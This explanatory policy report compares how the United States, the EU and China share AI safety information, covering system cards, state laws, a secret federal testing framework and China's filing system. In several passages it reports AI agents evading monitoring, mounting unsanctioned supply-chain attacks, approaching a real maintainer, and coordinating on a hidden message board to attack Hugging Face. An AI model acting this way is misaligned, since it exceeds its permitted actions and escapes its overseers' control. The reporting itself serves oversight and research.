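# National attitudes to sharing AI safety information and their effect on international cooperation

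## What is AI safety information, and who gets to see it?

AI safety information is what a developer or tester knows about the dangers of an AI model. It includes the results of safety tests and the methods behind them, the safeguards in the product, the developer's plans for severe risks, and records of incidents. Some of it is published online, some goes only to a government office or to a contractor under a confidentiality agreement, and some never leaves the company. Countries have different rules and habits for sharing this information, and the differences matter most for frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. These models affect people everywhere, but only a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build them.

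### One finding and its five audiences

On the night of 6 August 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Under OpenAI's safety framework, its written plan for finding and responding to severe risks, a model has critical cyber capabilities if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. So does a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

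OpenAI announced the finding to the public within a day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and said it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that the model met the threshold and disclosed that it had delayed parts of the release. The model came out two days later, together with the much more detailed *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card describes, for example, a test in which OpenAI's experts had Astra look for a way to attack a widely used web browser, supervising it for safety but giving it no ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. OpenAI withheld the browser's name, the detailed configuration and the mechanics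 of the attack because some systems might still lack a fix.

No regulator in OpenAI's home country licenses AI models. The nearest thing is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing and standards office in the US Commerce Department, which has access to information the public does not. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, five companies, including OpenAI, have agreed to let CAISI test models before release. They also supply versions with weaker safeguards, which matters because a model that refuses dangerous requests can look less capable than it is. CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by the time of that report. There is a dispute in Washington over how much of this work CAISI may publish. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had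 told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order. CAISI published at least one assessment afterwards, in July, but it was of a Chinese model.

That executive order, of 2 June 2026, also gave a role to the National Security Agency (NSA). The Republican senator Ted Budd summarised the order's terms in a letter to the White House, published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency are to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A government finding about a model like Astra could therefore remain unknown even to the company that built it. In its August notice, OpenAI promised tests by "relevant government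 agencies" but did not name them.

Outside testers get access by contract. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for developers, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This is slightly at odds with OpenAI's own success against a hardened browser. A difference in targets or set-up may explain the discrepancy (OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at once), but readers can notice it only because both results are public.

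The last audience was a foreign government. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI safety institute (a government-backed body that tests advanced models), examined Astra before launch. It found that Astra could control the content of its written reasoning far better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, an ability that could help it evade monitoring. On 28 September AISI published a further finding that, in simulations, Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI had reported nearly the opposite from its own test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went after off-limits targets in 56% of trials and Astra never did. The two simulations differ, so both findings may be sound. If AISI had kept its finding private, the public would have had a more favourable view of Astra.

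### The kinds of safety information

Much of what outsiders know about Astra comes from its system card (some developers call it a model card), a document published with a model that describes its abilities, safety tests and safeguards. The developer writes the card about its own product and can correct it later. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health test within three weeks because it had misconfigured the test. Its American rival Anthropic (2026) had to remove a quotation from the card for its Claude Mythos Preview model because the quotation came from a different model.

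Most such cards centre on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help with, for example, a biological or cyber attack. One of AISI's evaluations uses a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished it before. AISI cautioned that the network had no defenders watching it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows a danger to small, poorly protected networks but does not establish whether the model could take over a well-defended one.

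Most people would ask for results like these. A hospital can use them to judge how urgently it must patch its systems, and a researcher can use them to track how fast a danger is growing. A score alone gives an attacker little more than a hint about which model to try, but the full record of a successful test may contain a working attack. During one evaluation, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI had to start reporting them to the software's maintainers.

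A score is also hard to interpret without the test method. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark built from 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI warned in the card that this score may overstate the model's ability. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one instead. OpenAI then built a new test from flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Anyone who knows the method can make this sort of criticism or repeat the test. But publishing a test in full has risks. Later models may learn the answers in training, which would spoil the test, and a good set of questions about making a pathogen is partly a guide to making one. OpenAI keeps one of its biological question sets unpublished and showed its detailed biological attack scenarios only to selected third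 parties.

Safeguards are measures to prevent the misuse of a model's dangerous abilities. They include training the model to refuse, automatic monitors, account bans and protection against theft of the model. Outsiders who know about the safeguards can judge whether they are adequate for the danger. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. The case for secrecy is stronger for safeguards than for most other safety information, and the card contains some evidence for it. OpenAI's internal testers could read the model's private reasoning and the rules its safeguards apply, and the company reports that this gave them a significant advantage in finding ways around the safeguards. Attackers with the same information would presumably gain a similar advantage. OpenAI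 therefore published a summary and kept the full safeguards report internal.

Safety frameworks carry almost no such risk. When OpenAI called Astra "critical", anyone could look up the term and see what the company had promised to do. Publication mainly exposes the developer, because outsiders can now hold it to the text. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a recurring expert grading of AI companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came near a danger threshold. Such changes are easy to document when the pledges are published. Developers can protect themselves by using noncommittal wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks for its promise to share information with governments and industry peers,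 because the promise relied on phrases such as "may" and "aim to".

Incident reports describe things that have already gone wrong, and AISI has published one about itself. In *Incident Report*, it disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during a cyber test in which they had access to the open internet and some safety filters were switched off. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the institute's technical paper as reporting 19 instances in 122 attempts between 25 and 28 July 2026, with no real-world harm that AISI knew of. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and approached the maintainer of a real project as part of an attempted supply-chain attack. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described the episode as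 one of a growing number of such disclosures.

Other testers can use a report like this to check their own set-ups. OpenAI did something similar when it built the off-limits-target test for Astra from an incident of its own, in which agents under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But an early report can expose a weakness before anyone has fixed it, and a company that expects embarrassment has a reason to stay quiet.

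When a developer releases a model's weights, its trained parameters, others can run, test and modify the model. Outsiders then do not have to rely on the developer's account of it. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their cyber abilities matched those of closed models from four to seven months earlier. But anyone can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Outsiders cannot learn from the weights what the developer found in its own tests. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made V4-Pro, has published no safety framework.

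### Open to the public and open to the state

There are two ways to share all of this information. Public disclosure means publishing it, and confidential reporting means giving it to a regulator or other government body that does not publish it. Developers commonly use both. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends that companies publish summaries of how they govern the models they use in-house and send the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. It notes that California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already require incident reporting.

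Public disclosure can also be partial. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes four levels of disclosure for outside reviews of a developer: publishing nothing, only the fact that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. Publishing nothing carries the least risk of leaking something harmful, but it gives the public no accountability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting developers redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially sensitive material from a report, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

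Calling a country "transparent" about AI may mean that the public can see what developers know, or that the state can. A country can easily have one without the other, because they depend on different institutions. Public disclosure depends on company habits, publication laws, and a press and research community that read the documents. Confidential reporting requires an agency with the authority to request information and the staff to understand it. A government that already gets the information it wants in private may also see little need to make companies publish.

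In the United States, the leading developers publish long and sometimes unflattering system cards, while the government withholds its own arrangements for testing their models. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for these tests in August 2026 but had still not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration, but in early November the administration declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The pattern in China seems to be the reverse. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at any of the three Chinese companies it graded, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud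 and DeepSeek, and it attributed all three ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety. This evidence is indirect, since a regulator that is strict about some dangers may not look into others.

The split could affect international cooperation in two ways. National differences in disclosure might prevent countries from agreeing on shared standards for testing AI, and they might make safety claims from different countries impossible to compare. Either could happen without the other. In July 2026 the British and American institutes ran "The Last Ones" on Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. The institutes needed access to the model for this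 comparison, but not a system card from Moonshot. Comparing what developers report about their own models is harder, even within one company. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that safety scores in its older cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and test sets keep changing.

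## What must developers in the United States and Europe disclose?

American companies began publishing system cards voluntarily. California has required similar documents since 1 January 2026, when its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. Similar laws in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union also requires developers to document their safety tests, but mainly for a regulator to read. The American federal government has no such law. It spent 2026 building a testing programme and has refused to publish the programme's rules.

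| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Training compute above which a model is covered | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
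| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office of the European Commission |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

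### Three state laws on one template

The three state laws share most of their definitions, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The heavier duties fall only on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including their affiliates. The laws address catastrophic risks and do not cover bias or privacy. A risk is "catastrophic" if a model could contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

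Lawyers' accounts of New York's act differ slightly. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists a threshold of 100 people and an additional condition that the model cost more than $100 million to train. Those figures match the bill the legislature passed in June 2025. The state has since amended the act to bring it closer to California's, so Davis Wright Tremaine's version is probably the current one.

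The definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are not limited to American companies. Alibaba's revenue, for example, is far above $500 million, though it is harder for an outsider to establish whether any of its models passes the computing threshold.

A large developer must publish its safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards then apply, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it handles the risks of using its models in-house. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It may still weaken a pledge, as several companies have done, if it does so openly.

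Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Under the Illinois text, a system card containing this information is enough, so a company that already publishes long cards has little new to write. The legal minimum is much less detailed than the Astra card. A few paragraphs on which dangers the company tested for, what it found and whom it hired to check might well satisfy it.

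Other information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents, and large developers in California and Illinois must also send summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The version of the Illinois bill that the state Senate passed exempts both kinds of report from freedom-of-information requests, and California has a similar exemption. Illinois officials are to produce a yearly report with anonymised totals, the first due in 2029.

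The definition of a critical incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model's deception can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it subverts the developer's own controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents does not obviously fit any of these descriptions.

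Developers may redact their disclosures as needed to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In Illinois they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. From 2028 Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, which California and New York do not. The auditor can see the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and the state receives the same redacted copy. The auditor will therefore know things that the officials enforcing the law do not, unless the attorney general opens an investigation and obtains more information.

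### Europe's regulator reads more than the public

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American one, and has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Companies anywhere in the world that put such a model on the European market must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

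The act gives little detail on how to meet these duties. More is in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission and finished in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. A company that does not sign must still comply with the act and show the Commission its compliance in some other way.

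A signatory writes a safety framework and a "model report" for each model. The model report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and includes test results, samples of the model's inputs and outputs during testing, the safeguards, and reports from outside evaluators. The company sends the safety framework to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI regulation, within five business days of adopting it. The model report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith can send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to send the full one. The company can redact information only where national security law requires it. That exception would presumably cover a classified American finding about a model.

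Unlike the Chinese filing system, the European procedure does not require the AI Office to approve a model before launch. But the office can demand more documents, test the model itself and propose fines.

Developers have to publish much less of this. The AI Act requires them to publish a summary of the content they trained a model on, but not safety results. Under the code, signatories must publish summarised versions of their safety framework and model reports only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can leave out whatever would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The company makes the first judgement about what is necessary, so it could perhaps comply with the code while publishing nothing about the risks of a particular model, which California does not allow large developers to do.

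Europe's incident rules cover more than the American ones. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model to the AI Office within five days, even if nobody is hurt. An attack like the one on Hugging Face fits that category more easily than it fits the American rules. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death.

As a result, officials in Brussels may hold fuller written accounts of American models than officials in Sacramento do. California relies on the public to read the main documents, and its Office of Emergency Services receives only the reports on incidents and internal use. The European public depends more on the AI Office to scrutinize developers' disclosures.

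### The federal story of 2026

State and European laws require documents from developers, while the US federal government sought access to the models themselves. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement for early access. A developer could ask the government whether a model under development was a "covered frontier model", a label that the NSA's director assigns based on the classified cyber tests. If it was, the developer could give the government access under nondisclosure terms for up to 30 days before any other outside partner had it. The developer and the government would then choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order states explicitly that it creates no licensing or preclearance requirement.

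Confidential testing predated the new order. Earlier agreements gave a federal standards agency access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without providing for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The new order dealt mainly with cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, whereas the state laws and the European code also cover biological weapons and loss of control.

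On 12 June the Commerce Department turned to compulsion, using export-control powers against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), and the department had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model. Export controls are aimed at foreigners, but *The Captured Exception*, a commentary on the affair, reports that Anthropic had no realistic way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off worldwide. The department later let some "trusted partners" back onto Mythos 5 without naming them or explaining how it had chosen them. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models returned on 1 July.

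OpenAI was more accommodating. On 26 June, while the public still had no access to Anthropic's two models, it launched GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners and announced that it had limited the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". By 8 July the administration had given the go-ahead for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these episodes amount to licensing. Industry executives seem to partly agree. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that they think skipping the voluntary review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards.

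Officials finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. On 3 August, one of them told reporters that it was not classified, but that the White House was not going to broadcast unclassified things "to everyone". Staff briefed the companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, leaving American allies, researchers and other companies without them.

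Outsiders know of the contents only through people in or near those meetings. Ramkumar's sources described a framework for closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. In practice it would cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but might not cover Meta and SpaceX, and American open-weight models were exempt. The sources also warned that a developer and the White House might disagree about which abilities are state of the art. By 5 August, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) was reporting that the administration might extend the framework to open models.

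On 7 August, Protect Democracy requested the text itself, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the programme (*Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight*, 2026). It also requested records on GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House had launched in July to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. The group sued on 1 September. Two weeks later, Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government had sent 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly".

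In a court filing on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE, the documents naming trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, replied on 30 October on behalf of all four agencies in the case. The agencies had found 30 records and would not release any part of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an account on a small website, goes through the letter and the accompanying index, in which the government describes each record without revealing its contents.

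| Withheld records | Date | Pages | Exemptions cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages (emails and one Commerce Department letter) telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model before release | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

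Exemption 1 protects national security information, and the government warned in its letter of "grave damage" from unauthorised disclosure. Exemption 3 covers material that another statute keeps secret, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. The government used it to withhold the partner names because they came from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. Exemption 5 covers internal deliberation, presidential communications and legal advice.

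Two of these exemptions seem hard to apply to the framework itself. Exemption 1 covers only properly classified documents, but in August an official described the framework as unclassified. The government may have classified it since, which American rules allow under certain conditions, or the official may have been imprecise. Exemption 5 usually protects the discussion before a decision more readily than the decision itself. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, made the related argument to The Daily Signal that the agencies carrying out the framework do not have executive privilege. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the exemptions by 6 November.

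The messages about trusted partners listed in the index begin on 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished writing the rules. The government cited only one record, the draft executive order, as the legal authority for both programmes. It listed no records that it described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

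### Is there a good reason for the secrecy?

According to The Daily Signal, the administration's defenders have cited national security and said the document is still evolving. They have not made the argument at length in public, but much of it is easy to infer. A developer that knew the exact tests and thresholds could tune a model to score just below the thresholds. A hostile government could learn which attacks American agencies can measure. Hackers could use a list of trusted partners to find organisations that have early access to an unusually capable hacking tool and may be easier to break into than the developer.

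Cooperation may also depend on confidentiality. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies in the programme could face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of simulated attacks. A company has less reason to volunteer if its answers may become public. The Service also notes the danger that federal systems collecting sensitive details about many models will become attractive targets themselves.

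Most critics concede part of this. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Protect Democracy asks for the procedure, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the criteria for access, but not for the benchmarks or thresholds. It argues that without the disclosures it seeks, Congress cannot oversee the programme, courts cannot review it and a company left off the list of trusted partners cannot find out why.

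The Center for American Progress goes further and imagines the president giving the Republican National Committee early access and denying it to the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that this has happened and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it argues that outsiders could not tell.

The safety argument seems to show the harm of secrecy better than the political one. Protect Democracy contrasts the framework with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on what had gone wrong. METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study the behaviour of AI systems, published their own analysis the same day. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and how some 700 of them had joined the attack. Other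 developers could start checking their own systems for the same behaviour within about six weeks of the incident. But they cannot find out whether the government checks for it in its review, or whether the fixes they are now designing will conflict with federal requirements.

The reasons for hiding tests and partner names do not obviously apply to a seven-page description of a voluntary procedure. The document may contain a few sensitive thresholds, but agencies can normally black those out and release the rest. The government holds that no part of it is fit for release, which is a strong claim because an official had called the document unclassified three months earlier.

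### Two American policies for the same models

The United States does not seem to have a single attitude to disclosure. When OpenAI launched Astra, California's law required it to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, but any federal assessment of the model's cyber abilities could remain classified.

The two policies also openly conflict. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state law regulating AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker, quoted by the Daily Herald, blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass similar legislation and called many of them "captive to special interests". According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws was circulating in Washington in June. If Congress passed a similar bill that overrode these three laws, developers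 would no longer have to publish system cards, though they might continue out of habit.

All three states allow a developer to comply by meeting a designated federal standard that is substantially equivalent to their own rules. Illinois also requires that the standard mandate independent audits at least as strict as the state's, and that its emergency management agency name the standard on its website. A framework that the agency's own lawyers may not be able to read would be very unlikely to qualify.

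For now, the state laws have effects well beyond those states. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers them a de facto national standard because the largest developers will operate both in those states and in the rest of the country. People in other countries can also read the safety frameworks that California requires developers to publish on their websites.

The federal rules give foreign governments no such help. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) lists as unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Britain's AISI examined Astra before its launch in September, a month after officials had finished the framework, so in practice there was some room for such sharing. The 28 withheld messages might show whether AISI needed Washington's permission.

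## Who sees the results of safety tests in China?

Before a company can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must complete a filing (*beian*), in which China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), assesses and registers the service. The CAC sees the company's test results and can try the model itself. It does not need the developer's agreement, unlike American officials, who test unreleased models because the developers have agreed to it. The Chinese public is told only which services have been registered.

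### From application to filing number

A company that offers a chatbot in China gets its main duties from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven authorities issued jointly in July 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice means nearly every chatbot or image generator open to the public. The Measures do not cover models that a company uses only for its own research or in-house work, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out.

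The company has to file twice, and Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Cybersecurity 2026* that this is still required. An "algorithm filing" goes to the central CAC under rules first written for recommendation algorithms, and lawyers regard it as largely a formality. The generative AI filing goes to the CAC's provincial office and is much harder. The fullest account of the second filing is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. The lawyers contradicted one another on some points and said the procedure kept changing, so some details may be out of date.

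The company submits a report on its own security assessment, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also opens test accounts so that officials can use the model before launch. Some of the lawyers said that the CAC hires outside agencies to do this testing. If the officials are unhappy with the model's answers, the company adjusts it and tries again, sometimes over several rounds. A filing may stall rather than be rejected outright. China Briefing reports that intermediaries quote between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to help with one filing.

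Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who says companies merely register their assessments, and Matt Sheehan, who argues that regulators created something closer to a licence by refusing to accept them until satisfied. Sheehan's description seems to fit the lawyers' accounts better.

### Question banks and pass marks

To prepare, the company can work through a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but its introduction says it supports filing, testing and evaluation. It sets numerical targets for the model and its training data.

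| What the company checks | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of 31 listed risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions judged by people and 1,000 by software | 90% for each method |
| The model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| The model answers questions it should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
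| Training data contain no illegal or "unhealthy" material | Not applicable | 4,000 items of each data type judged by people and 10% of the data by software | 96% for people, 98% for software |

A model can therefore give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass. It cannot pass by avoiding politics altogether, because the questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. It must update this library at least weekly and its question banks at least monthly, and repeat its assessment after important model updates.

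The company runs all these tests itself or picks a contractor to run them. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a Bit Wise explainer of an earlier draft with the same 2,000-question minimum, quotes the technology company NetEase advising developers to aim higher because provincial officials often do. NetEase recommended 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a 97% refusal rate. Officials also run their own tests, and the CAC has published no description of them.

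### How much of the test concerns severe risks?

Most of the standard deals with content security, the regulatory aim of keeping a model's output lawful and politically acceptable. The standard sorts 31 risks into five groups and requires the main question bank to include a minimum number of questions on each risk.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions for the group |
|---|---|---|
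| Violations of "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation | 7 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 40 |
| Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of human control | 0 | 0 |

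These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, three quarters of them about the first two groups. The developer can distribute the other 870 as it likes. It might include questions about making a pathogen under "endangering national security" or "promotion of terrorism", but it could pass without asking any. The refusal test only has to cover the first two groups.

The method would also miss much of the danger. In the Chinese tests, testers only ask the model questions and grade its answers, whereas Britain's AISI has models attack a simulated network. China Media Project, a research group critical of Chinese information controls, calls the Chinese approach "red-teaming", which usually means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, but Bit Wise notes that the draft standard did not require testers to trick the model into giving a forbidden answer. The final standard does require companies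 to watch for malicious inputs, audit their code and check the model for hidden backdoors. Those measures mainly protect the service from attackers, and officials learn little from them about whether an attacker could use the model against someone else.

The standard's predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, published in February 2024, briefly covered severe risks. It told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons, but gave no tests for these risks. The May 2024 draft dropped the passage, and the final list of risks does not restore it. Officials may still have been interested in such risks. *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that in January 2025 the responsible standards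 committee proposed separate standards on loss of control and others on cyber misuse.

### What the public can look up

When the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) accepts the filing, the Hangzhou company's chatbot joins an official list. The CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), published on 20 November, announced 133 newly filed services, bringing the total to 1,245 by the end of October. Another 955 products had completed a simpler local registration because they only use a model that someone else has already filed. A live product must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number.

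The standard also requires providers to tell users about a service's limitations, the personal information it collects and, in summary, its models and algorithms, but not its test results. Bit Wise notes that the government announces only successful filings, so users can check that a chatbot passed but cannot see its score or how many rounds of changes officials demanded. Companies rarely publish test results themselves. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) cites a count of releases by nine leading developers, though it adds that they may have run other tests privately.

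The number of listed services gives some reason to doubt how closely officials look at each one. The list had 190 entries in August 2024 and, according to Digital Policy Alert, 796 at the end of February 2026. Since then it has grown by about 56 a month. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said in 2024 that the CAC was already struggling with the number of filings and was considering reserving the thorough procedure for high-risk models.

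### Reporting incidents and labelling content

After launch, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities under Article 14 of the Interim Measures. General cybersecurity rules in force since November 2025 also require network operators to report more serious incidents, normally within four hours. This deadline is much shorter than those in the American state laws, but the Chinese rules were written for events such as breaches and outages. A worrying result in a company's own laboratory may not trigger either duty if it involves no attack or illegal content.

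Officials have also started to plan for AI emergencies. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, along with animal epidemics and financial anomalies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes emergency response guidelines for generative AI services, which the authorities drafted in December 2024 and updated in September 2025. The guidelines set out procedures for handling incidents, but Concordia AI found in *AI Safety in China #23* that they mention frontier risks only briefly.

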